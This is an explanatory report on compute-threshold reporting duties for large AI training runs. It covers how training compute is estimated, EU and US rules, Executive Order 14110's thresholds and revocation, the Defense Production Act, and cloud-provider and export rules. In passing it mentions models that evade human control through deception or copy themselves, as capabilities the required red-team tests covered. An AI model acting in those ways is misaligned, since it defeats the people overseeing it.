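# Reporting requirements for large AI training runs: compute thresholds and the legal instruments behind them

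## Training compute, reporting duties and the kinds of law that can impose them

Under a reporting requirement for large AI training runs, a developer must tell a public authority about any AI model whose training takes more than a set amount of computation, called the compute threshold. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, set the first compute threshold. The European Union, South Korea and the states of California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that use one. Most US texts set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and a general-purpose model above it is usually called a frontier model. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25, a tenth as much, and presumes that a general-purpose model above it carries "systemic risk".

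A reporting duty requires a developer to give information to an authority, whereas a duty to publish requires it to post a document for anyone to read, without having to send it to an official. The case for reporting starts from how little governments used to know. According to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), governments until recently learnt of a new leading model only when its developer announced it publicly, unless the company chose to tell them earlier.

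### Operations and operations per second

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers, until the model performs well on the training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Most are floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored with a movable decimal point. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, points out that the US order of 2023 also counted operations on whole numbers, while the EU Act counts only FLOP.

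Engineers measure a chip's speed in operations per second. The abbreviations are easy to confuse, because "FLOPs" can mean a number of operations and "FLOPS" commonly means the rate. Pistillo and colleagues compare the count to the distance a car has covered and the rate to its speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations if it runs at that speed for a week. At the same speed, a single chip would need roughly 10,000 years to reach 10^26 operations.

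A threshold in operations applies to a model that somebody has trained or plans to train, while a threshold in operations per second applies to a computing cluster, whose owner may have to report without training anything. Confusing the two leads to mistakes about who has to report. The 2023 order contained both.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

A developer can work out the figure from the design of the model or from the hardware. For most language models the design method comes down to one line:

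training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, the fragment of a word that the model processes. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains the factor of six. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and the backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about four. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 34 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.4 × 10^13), or about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the usual US threshold of 10^26 operations.

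The formula is a usable approximation. It omits computation that grows with the length of the text the model processes at once. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 operations from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%. For models that activate only part of their network for each token, the formula uses only the active parameters.

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

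training compute = number of chips × peak speed of a chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. They lose the rest mainly while waiting for data or for one another. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 25,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second (close to that of Nvidia's H100), performs 10^19 operations per second and reaches 10^26 operations after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Erben and colleagues put utilisation for language models between 20% and 60%, so the same cluster would need between 77 and 231 days. They also found that leading training runs usually last two to four months. By July 2024, xAI had a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which would pass 10^26 operations in 29 days at 40% utilisation.

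When developers have disclosed enough to apply both methods, the two give similar results, and even with some guessed inputs the results generally differ by no more than a factor of two. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, accepts both methods in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute but calls the design formula more precise. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulators because it is simple and doesn't require companies to reveal their architecture or the size of their dataset. They still want developers to report both figures, so that a mismatch can prompt questions.

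### What goes into the count

Neither formula specifies which computation to count, and Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard. The most detailed official answer is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). As a general rule, the Commission wants developers to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. That covers pre-training (the long initial run on a broad dataset), later fine-tuning on narrower data, and the generation of artificial training data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation used to generate all 100 counts.

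The Commission's count of training compute excludes safety testing, failed experiments, operations repeated only to save memory, and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs help train a smaller one. The Frontier Model Forum would also exclude repeated operations and discarded versions of a model. Both count operations equally regardless of numerical precision, so switching to a coarser number format may shorten training but does not lower the count.

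Heim and Koessler favor a narrower measure that counts only pre-training compute. They argue that the known statistical relations between compute and performance describe pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually adds only around 1% to the total. Fine-tuning is also done repeatedly, often by other companies, which makes it awkward to measure. The argument that fine-tuning adds little compute was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model after pre-training, to improve the model's reasoning, and a count limited to pre-training would miss that share.

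The Commission accepts an estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 operations may therefore have used anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, a range that includes the EU threshold. This doesn't matter for a model ten times over the threshold, but for a model close to it, the counting rules can determine whether a duty exists.

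### Why lawmakers chose compute

The main attraction of a compute threshold is probably that a developer can estimate the total before training begins, since it must reserve chips and plan a budget long before a large run. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists, and the number of users is unknown until release, so an authority that wants to hear about a model before or during training has few other measures to use.

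Compute also tracks capability, but only broadly. Researchers have established "scaling laws", which describe how a model's errors in predicting text shrink regularly as training compute grows. Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models that show this pattern. Compute predicts average performance across many tasks much better than it predicts performance on any one task. A developer that trains with less compute to stay under a threshold will generally get a weaker model.

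The number can also be checked afterwards. Cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, and an outsider who knows the type of chip can convert those hours into a rough count of operations without seeing the model. The Commission estimated 6.5 × 10^23 operations for one unnamed language model, based on 370,000 chip-hours listed in the developer's documentation and an assumed 50% utilisation of H100 chips.

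A threshold near the top of the compute range also spares university groups and small companies, while the developers above it can afford to file reports. Pistillo and colleagues cite a statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million, and estimates of $70 million to $290 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. California's legislature tried to spare smaller developers directly in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that covered a model only if its training compute also cost more than $100 million, but the governor vetoed it.

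Pistillo, Van Arsdale, Heim and Winter hold that a compute threshold should work as a filter. It picks out models that deserve a closer look, and that closer look establishes the risk, which compute alone does not measure. Heim and Koessler agree that crossing a threshold is a good reason to require notification, testing and risk assessment, but hold that the results should determine which safeguards a developer must keep in place. This reasoning seems sound, particularly for reporting requirements. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some paperwork, whereas a ban or a licence refusal on the same evidence would burden the developer far more.

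Lennart Heim co-wrote all three of the studies that provide most of the argument, so the agreement among these authors is narrower than the number of papers suggests. But a separate group that advised California's governor reached a similar view. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and want lawmakers to be able to replace the metric as well as the number. More efficient training methods, among other things, weaken the link between a fixed number and a level of capability.

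### The trigger of a duty and its content

The threshold decides who must report. What they must report is a separate choice, and laws with the same threshold can ask for very different things. Belfield sorts the requirements on developers into four groups:

- notice to the government before a large training run;
- information about physical security and cybersecurity, above all the protection of the trained parameters (the "weights") from theft;
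- reports of large data centres and of large computing jobs for foreign cloud customers;
- the results of safety tests.

The EU Act adds serious incidents, which a developer has to report when they occur, possibly long after training has ended.

These contents become available at different times. Before a run, a developer can state how many chips it will use, for how long and at what expected utilisation, and can outline the architecture. Erben and colleagues suggest that it report this when it commits the compute, typically three to four weeks before training starts. They concede that this notice has limited value for judging risk, because there is no model to assess yet, so they propose a fuller report once training is complete and another when the model is final. The early notice is still useful, because an authority that receives only test results may learn of the model too late to prepare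 its own evaluation.

A duty to report on data centres can apply even if no training run takes place. The natural trigger for it is the cluster's capacity, in operations per second, or the customer's identity.

### Legal instruments, from the hardest to undo to the easiest

The same duty can rest on several kinds of law, which differ in who makes them and in what it takes to end them.

A **statute** is a law made by a legislature. In the US Congress, both chambers must pass the same text and the president must sign it, unless two thirds of each chamber override a veto. State legislatures and governors follow a similar process. The EU's closest equivalent is, confusingly, called a regulation. The Commission proposes it, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree. Repealing or amending a statute means going through the whole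 procedure again. This makes statutes hard to change, but the same procedure also stops many bills from becoming law, as the veto of SB 1047 illustrates. Some statutes contain a sunset clause, which ends them on a set date unless the legislature renews them. Courts can also strike down a statute, and Congress can displace a state statute with federal law (preemption).

**Delegated act or decree.** A legislature can put the reporting duty in a statute and let the executive adjust the details. In the EU, the Commission adopts a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a set period. Either body can also withdraw the delegated power. The AI Act allows the Commission to amend its compute threshold in this way. In South Korea, the president issues a decree after the cabinet deliberates on it, without a vote in the National Assembly. The decree lasts until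 the government replaces it or the Assembly changes the underlying statute. These instruments can change a threshold within months. They cannot repeal the reporting duty, but they can raise the threshold so high that the duty applies to no one.

**Agency rule.** A US federal agency can make binding rules if a statute gives it the power. It usually does so through notice-and-comment rulemaking under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposed rule, which is not binding, and names its legal authority. Anyone may then send written comments, commonly over 30 to 60 days. The agency must consider the comments and explain its reasons when it publishes the final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later.

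To repeal a final rule, the agency generally has to go through the same steps again and give reasons for the change. Congress can overturn the rule by legislation, and a court can set it aside if the agency exceeded its powers or reasoned badly. In 2024, the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Pistillo and colleagues conclude from this that Congress must now be explicit if it wants an agency to set or revise a compute threshold.

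Rulemaking can be too slow for a technology that changes within months. An agency may skip the comment period for "good cause", such as when delay would harm the public interest. Agencies regularly do so, at the risk of a lawsuit over procedure. Congress could also authorise an agency to issue a rule first and take comments afterwards. Review deadlines seem to help too. Pistillo and colleagues cite a study in which US agencies were more likely to re-examine their rules when they had a clear interval for doing so.

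A US president can issue an executive order by signing it, without a vote or comment period, but the order must rest on a power that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president. Executive orders direct federal agencies, so imposing a duty on a private company requires statutory authority and often an agency rule as well. Any later president can revoke an order by signing another, though this does not by itself repeal final rules that agencies have already made under it. President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and less than fifteen months after President Biden signed it. Three days later, Trump signed another order telling agencies to review the actions they had taken under Order 14110 and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy.

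Under a voluntary agreement, companies promise a government that they will share information. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced safety commitments from seven firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No legislature votes on such an agreement, and a company can abandon it without breaking any reporting law. However, Pistillo and colleagues argue that a public commitment to security testing could create a duty of care, a legal responsibility to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others, and that a court might consider training compute when deciding how much security was necessary. They are predicting how judges could reason, not describing settled law.

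A single duty often draws on more than one of these instruments. The EU's AI Act contains the duty to notify and the 10^25 threshold, which the Commission can change by delegated act. The rules on what counts toward the threshold are in the Commission's guidelines, which it can amend or withdraw on its own. The law firm Freshfields says in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* that the guidelines are not binding but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Whether a developer has to report a model near the threshold may therefore depend on the guidelines, which are the easiest part of the scheme to change.

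## The US executive order of 2023 and its revocation

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 covered many aspects of artificial intelligence, from biological weapons to workers' rights, and most of it gave instructions to federal agencies. The reporting duty is in section 4.2, which gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing powerful general-purpose models, or showed an intent to, and from anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster. Section 4.2 also dealt with cloud providers that have foreign customers, under a different statute.

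Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* calls the order unusual because it placed direct obligations on private companies. The wording is slightly less direct, since the order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require the reports. A company therefore probably had no duty to report until the Commerce Department asked it to. This matters when judging whether the order ever had any effect.

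### Three interim thresholds

The text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) contains three numerical tests:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations;
- a model trained mainly on biological sequence data (such as the letter codes of DNA or proteins) with more than 10^23 operations;
- a computing cluster in a single data centre, with network links above 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

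Biden meant these numbers to be temporary. The Commerce Department was to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence, replace the numbers with its own technical conditions, and then update those conditions regularly.

The cluster test picked out sites that could quickly train a model reportable under the general model test. At 40% utilisation, a cluster exactly at the threshold would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

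The order doesn't explain how 10^26 was derived, and the best evidence of its origin is second-hand. Morrison Foerster cites a report in *Time* in which someone who attended a briefing on the order recalled an official saying that the administration had set the threshold to exclude the models of the day but probably catch the next generation. The firm compares the threshold with OpenAI's GPT-3, which took 3.14 × 10^23 operations to train, about 1/318 as many. If the account in *Time* is right, officials chose the number because it was just above existing models, not because anyone had found that danger begins there.

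The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, about a third of the compute used for GPT-3. The order doesn't explain this gap either. A plausible reason is that a fairly small model of genes or proteins could still help someone design a pathogen, and a threshold meant for large language models would miss it.

Besides setting numerical thresholds, the order defined the "dual-use foundation models" that developers were to report on. Such a model was trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, had at least tens of billions of parameters and worked across many contexts. It also had to perform very well, or be easily modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threatened security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control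 through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards for users.

Morrison Foerster suggests that the drafters assumed any model above a numerical threshold would also meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model. That assumption is reasonable at 10^26 operations but doubtful at 10^23. Training a model with 5 billion parameters on 3.4 trillion tokens of genetic data takes about 1.02 × 10^23 operations, at six operations per parameter per token. This model passes the biological threshold, but it has too few parameters to be a dual-use foundation model, and its data is hardly "broad". On a strict reading, its developer would have had nothing to report.

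### What the reports had to contain

Under section 4.2(a), developers had to give the government three kinds of information "on an ongoing basis":

- their current and planned training activities, including how they protected the training process against sophisticated physical and cyber threats;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, which are organised attempts to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done to improve safety.

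The National Institute of Standards and Technology had 270 days to write guidance on red-team testing. Until then, companies had to describe any tests they had already run on whether a model could make biological weapons easier to obtain, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, use tools to influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. The order did not require companies to run such tests before the guidance existed, and section 4.2(a) did not give Commerce the power to delay or forbid a training run.

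Fewer requirements applied to cluster owners. They had to report that the cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had, even if they never trained a model.

### The Defense Production Act as a legal basis

Section 4.2(a) cites the Defense Production Act (DPA) as its authority over companies. Congress passed the Act in 1950, after the outbreak of the Korean War. Its best-known powers let the government put its own orders ahead of other customers' and subsidise the production of critical goods. The reporting duty relied instead on section 705, which lets the government collect information.

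The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that was to run the scheme, gives the fullest account of that power in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Section 705 of the Defense Production Act allows the president to demand information, reports and records from any person, as may be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to administer the Act. This power expressly covers studies of whether US industry can support the national defence. An earlier executive order, 13603, had passed the power to Commerce, which passed it on to BIS.

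The scheme therefore depended on what "national defense" covers. The statutory definition includes military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and directly related activities, as well as some aid to foreign countries. Morrison Foerster also quotes a sentence that BIS left out, which adds emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. The firm asked whether compulsory disclosures about AI fall within the definition but did not answer.

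The argument against the order is that Congress gave the president this power under the Defense Production Act to learn whether industry could supply the country's defence, and Biden used it to supervise the safety of a commercial product in peacetime. A Bureau of Industry and Security press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), gives this objection some support. In it, one official describes "a system to identify capabilities emerging at the frontier of AI research", which sounds more like general oversight than military supply. Grabow (2026) makes a wider complaint about the Act in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, which criticises administrations of both parties for subsidising favoured industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense".

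BIS defended its use of the Act with four arguments:

1. Makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and security software already build AI into their products. The government needs to know which companies can supply the most capable models, in case it has to stimulate their development.
2. An unreliable model inside a weapon or vehicle could injure or kill people, so the government needs to know how developers train and test their models.
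3. An enemy could disable or manipulate a poorly protected model, so the government needs to know about developers' cybersecurity.
4. Adversaries could use such models to develop weapons, and the government may have to invest in countermeasures. For that it needs the results of tests for dangerous abilities.

The peacetime part of the objection is weak. The passages that BIS quotes do not limit section 705 to war or emergency, and the bureau regularly surveys industries for the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that the bureau and the Pentagon would jointly survey about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing in defence production.

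The objection about purpose is stronger, but it applies more to some parts of the report than to others. Questions about who is building which models, on what hardware and with what security resemble an ordinary industrial survey, which BIS says usually covers subjects such as supply chains, research and investment. A demand for test results on biological weapons is less like such a survey. It rests on the fourth argument, in which the industry's product is a threat to prepare for rather than something the armed forces may want to buy, as in the first three. Even so, the statute's definition includes "homeland security", and the president has much discretion under the statute. The government's reading looks defensible on the text, at least for a duty that only collects information. No court ruled on it while the order was in force.

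### From a survey to a proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, BIS sent a survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The later press release calls it a "pilot survey", but the companies had to answer it.

The survey was a single request, and the order called for continuing reports. On 9 September 2024 BIS therefore announced a proposed rule, which appeared in the Federal Register two days later, with comments due by 11 October. As the Bureau of Industry and Security laid it out, the procedure would have worked in stages:

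1. Each quarter, by the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company would email BIS about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. A notice due on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October.
2. BIS would reply with questions on the subjects listed in the order and on other matters of safety, reliability or national security. The company would have 30 days to answer.
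3. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct them. It would have seven days to answer requests for clarification.
4. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop writing.

Six months is much more warning than the three to four weeks before training that Erben and colleagues suggest. But because reports were due quarterly, a company that decided on 20 April to start a run in May would not have had to give notice until 15 July, by which time a two-month run could be over.

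The proposed rule would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, to organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. A university could count as a "company". The rule would not have covered a foreign developer that trained its models abroad, unless it used a US entity.

| | Order 14110 (October 2023) | Proposed rule (September 2024) |
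|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |
| Cluster network | Above 100 gigabits per second | Above 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster location | One data centre | No such condition |
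| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Quarterly, looking six months ahead |

BIS kept 10^26 for general models, although the order allowed it to choose another figure. Under its proposal, training would include fine-tuning as well as pre-training, and a multiplication followed by an addition would count as two operations. The proposal did not specify whether separate runs on the same model should be added together. For example, a developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning would have exceeded 10^26 only if the two stages were added together.

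The new cluster definition required a higher network speed, which excluded some slower clusters, but it also dropped the single-site condition, which brought in machines joined by a fast link across several buildings or sites. The words "without sparsity" probably made the biggest difference. Some chips can skip part of the arithmetic when enough of the numbers are zero, and manufacturers may quote a peak speed that assumes this. Morrison Foerster estimated that about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach the order's cluster threshold, using a rating of 1,979 trillion operations per second, which assumes sparsity. Without sparsity, the speed is about half, and reaching the threshold takes roughly 101,000 chips.

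The order did not specify whether to calculate a cluster's theoretical maximum with or without sparsity. For the cluster of 100,000 H100s that xAI had by July 2024, the maximum was nearly twice the threshold with sparsity and about 1% below it without.

When it published the proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the model and cluster thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, which for 15 companies is about 333 hours each, or eight weeks of full-time work for one person. This is a small cost for firms that spend tens of millions of dollars or more on a training run. The estimate of the number of companies is vague for an agency that had surveyed the industry eight months earlier, though the confidentiality of the answers may have limited what it could publish.

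### The revocation

BIS had not issued a final rule when the president changed, 101 days after the comment period closed. On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked Order 14110 in section 2(ggg), one entry in a long list. The notes to the US Code reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* confirm the number and the date. Some papers attribute the revocation to Order 14179, which called for a review of agencies' actions, but Trump signed that order on 23 January, after Order 14110 had been revoked.

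Because the rule was still only a proposal, no company ever owed a quarterly report under the order. Companies had already answered the survey before the revocation, which did not make their answers public. The DPA forbids the government to publish such information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence.

The revocation ended the instruction to Commerce to collect reports, but not its legal power to do so. BIS had cited the DPA, Order 13603 and Order 14110 as authority for its rule, and the first two remained in force. Commerce could still have legally finished the rule or sent out another survey, but it was no longer required to, and the review that Trump ordered on 23 January made either step less likely.

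If BIS had completed a final rule before 20 January, the quarterly reporting duty would have stayed in force after the order was revoked. Because BIS had not done so, the duty was much easier to end.

### Whether the threshold was "never triggered"

Developers had released few if any models above 10^26 operations before the revocation, which is why the order's threshold is often said never to have been triggered. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", citing data that the research group Epoch AI had published that April. The first models known to have passed the threshold came out in early 2025, within weeks of the revocation.

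A developer could owe a report long before it released a model, so a release after the revocation does not show that the developer never owed one. Section 4.2(a) covered "ongoing or planned" activities and applied even to companies that had only shown an intent to develop a relevant model. Large training runs usually last two to four months, so a model released a few weeks after the revocation was probably in training while the order was still in force, and its developer must have planned the run even earlier.

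BIS's proposal would have required a company to report a training run that it planned to conduct within six months, but section 4.2(b) of the order, read alone, supports a narrower requirement. That section, which contains the interim thresholds, refers to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which covers only finished models. This reading would make the references to planned training in section 4.2(a) almost pointless, since a developer would have nothing to report until the run was over.

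The 10^26 figure was also only one of three thresholds. A company could have to report a computing cluster, or a biological model trained with a thousandth as much compute. The absence of a general-purpose model above 10^26 is therefore not evidence about whether any company met the other two thresholds.

BIS stated that its January 2024 survey had collected information "responsive to the requirements of section 4.2(a)". The order therefore produced compulsory reporting, even though no publicly known general-purpose model had exceeded 10^26 operations by the time the order ended. A company's inclusion in the survey doesn't prove that it had crossed a threshold, because BIS chose the recipients by what they were developing or planning. The answers are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies had plans above the threshold.

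### The Defense Production Act since the revocation

Most of the DPA, the statute behind the order, expires on a set date unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, but the Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in the autumn of 2025. Most of its powers ended on 30 September 2025, according to *defense production act lapse effects on rated contracts and orders*, a note by the law firm Haynes Boone.

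The power to demand information, in section 705 of the Defense Production Act, lapsed when the Act expired. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the four provisions that continue regardless of the expiry date, and section 705 is not one of them. Congress revived the Act in November 2025 with a new expiry date of 30 January 2026, then in December extended it to September 2026 through the annual defence act.

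The latest extension, in H.R. 6500, is shorter and moves the Act's expiry from 30 September 2026 to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). Trump signed the bill on 2 September, as Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* reports. The Act was therefore in force in the autumn of 2026, and on 22 October Trump invoked its subsidy powers for oil production and refining, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

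The 2025 lapse came after the revocation, so it did not interrupt any reporting under Order 14110. A president who wanted to restore the 2023 scheme could again direct Commerce to use section 705, but Commerce could compel answers only as long as Congress kept renewing the Act.

H.R. 7688, a pending House bill, would renew the expiring powers for longer, to 30 September 2031 (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). It would also let the government put its own orders first only during declared emergencies and disasters, and add public health events to the definition of national defence. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill by 41 votes to none on 15 April 2026. By 13 August, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

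## Reports by cloud providers and investors under US trade and investment law

Cloud providers and investors can also know about large training runs, because many developers rent their chips from a cloud provider and most need outside money. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to report large training runs by foreign customers. Since January 2025 the Treasury Department has required US investors to report certain investments in Chinese AI developers. Both measures originated in the president's emergency powers over foreign commerce.

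### The 2024 proposal for cloud providers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. President Obama declared the emergency behind the cloud proposal on 1 April 2015, in response to foreign cyberattacks. The emergency lapses unless the president renews it each year, as Biden did in a notice of 26 March 2024. On 19 January 2021, Trump used it to issue Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), in which he directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify their foreign customers. Biden's Executive Order 14110 added reports on AI training and extended the requirements to foreign resellers of US cloud services. In the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023),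 he told Congress that this was a further step under the 2015 emergency.

Commerce combined the two orders in one proposed rule, published on 29 January 2024 as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule concerned "infrastructure as a service", in which a customer rents processors, storage or networks and runs its own software on them. Providers would have had to collect every customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, and verify the identity of foreign customers. For a company, these requirements would also have covered anyone who controlled it or owned at least 25% of it.

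A provider would also have had to report any transaction for a foreign person that could result in the training of a large model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. Signing a contract for such a training run would have triggered the requirement. An investment in a foreign developer made partly in cloud credits would also have triggered it if the investor had reason to believe the developer would spend the credits on such a model. The report would have been due within 15 days of the transaction or of the provider learning about it, so it could have reached Commerce before training began. A foreign reseller would have had 15 days to report to its US provider, which would have had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction.

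The bureau wanted each report to contain:

- the customer's name, owners, addresses and means of payment, and the time and internet address of each login used to manage the account;
- the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of AI chip;
- how the weights would be protected, and any serious security breach in the past four years.

The list did not include the results of safety tests. A provider that failed to report risked a civil penalty of $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violations carried up to 20 years in prison.

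The proposal set no compute threshold. BIS planned to publish the technical conditions later in "interpretive rules", which explain what an existing rule means and need no comment period, so it could have changed the threshold quickly. But BIS also called these conditions binding, and courts generally hold that interpretive rules lack the force of law, so a provider could probably have challenged a threshold set this way. Until Commerce acted, section 4.2(c) of Order 14110 set the interim conditions, which were more than 10^26 operations and a cluster that met the order's network and speed requirements.

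Commerce appears to have neither finalised nor formally withdrawn the proposal. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as not enacted in March 2025. By then Trump had revoked Order 14110. His own Order 13984 still supports the duty to identify customers, but the duty to report training runs came from Order 14110, which in the bureau's account also gave Commerce the authority to impose it. Commerce therefore lost more authority over these reports than over developers' reports, for which it still had the Defense Production Act.

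### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider already knows from its billing records which chips a customer uses, for how long, and who pays. It can report a run even if the developer is abroad and ignores US law. It also has less reason than the developer to understate the size of the run, though it may not want to lose a large customer.

Chip-hours give only a rough estimate of the number of operations. Suppose a customer rents 25,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, for 116 days, or about 70 million chip-hours. At 20% utilisation the chips perform 5 × 10^25 operations, which is half the usual US threshold. At 60% they perform 1.5 × 10^26, which is 50% above it, but the customer's bill is the same. The provider may be able to measure utilisation; if not, it has to ask the customer.

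A cloud provider may not know what a customer is using its chips for. The same chips can train a model, answer users' questions or simulate the weather, and with infrastructure as a service the customer controls the software. To address this, BIS proposed a broad definition of "knowledge" that included awareness of a high probability and deliberate avoidance of facts. Providers would also have had to describe each year the tools they used to detect large training runs. Even a diligent provider sees only its own share of the work. If a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations at one company and fine-tunes it with 3 × 10^25 at another, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, but each provider sees less than 10^26.

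When a developer trains on its own cluster, as xAI does, there is no separate provider to report the run, so only the developer could report it. The proposal also excluded foreign subsidiaries of US providers, and customers could have moved to foreign competitors. Some commenters on an earlier notice in 2021 doubted that identity checks would stop skilled attackers, who know how to get around them. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, supported the aim but called the proposed solutions ineffective.

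These limits suggest that cloud reports work best as a supplement to reporting by developers. They can alert a government to a foreign training run that nobody else would report, but to cover runs on a developer's own chips, the government has to require the developer to report them.

### Cloud customers under the export rule of November 2026

Commerce addressed cloud customers again in 2026, this time through an export control rule that took effect on 19 November, before the comment period. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), it mainly affects data centres outside the United States, whose operators may now have to identify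 their customers' customers.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an export-control measure of chip speed that accounts for numerical precision. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations and about a year to reach 10^25. The rule therefore covers customers far too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

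The Commerce Department's new export rule for advanced AI chips is mainly a licensing rule, but it also requires some reporting. Chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that recipients with US headquarters are exempt but must report monthly. None of the law-firm summaries mentions a duty to report individual training runs.

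The rule may face a challenge in court. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside export controls because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one.

### Investments in Chinese AI developers

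On 9 August 2023, less than three months before the AI order, Biden signed Executive Order 14105 on US investment in sensitive Chinese technology. It declared a new national emergency and left the details to the U.S. Department of the Treasury, which published its final rule, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), in the Federal Register on 15 November 2024. The rule, known as Part 850, has applied since 2 January 2025 and covers semiconductors, quantum technology and AI in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau.

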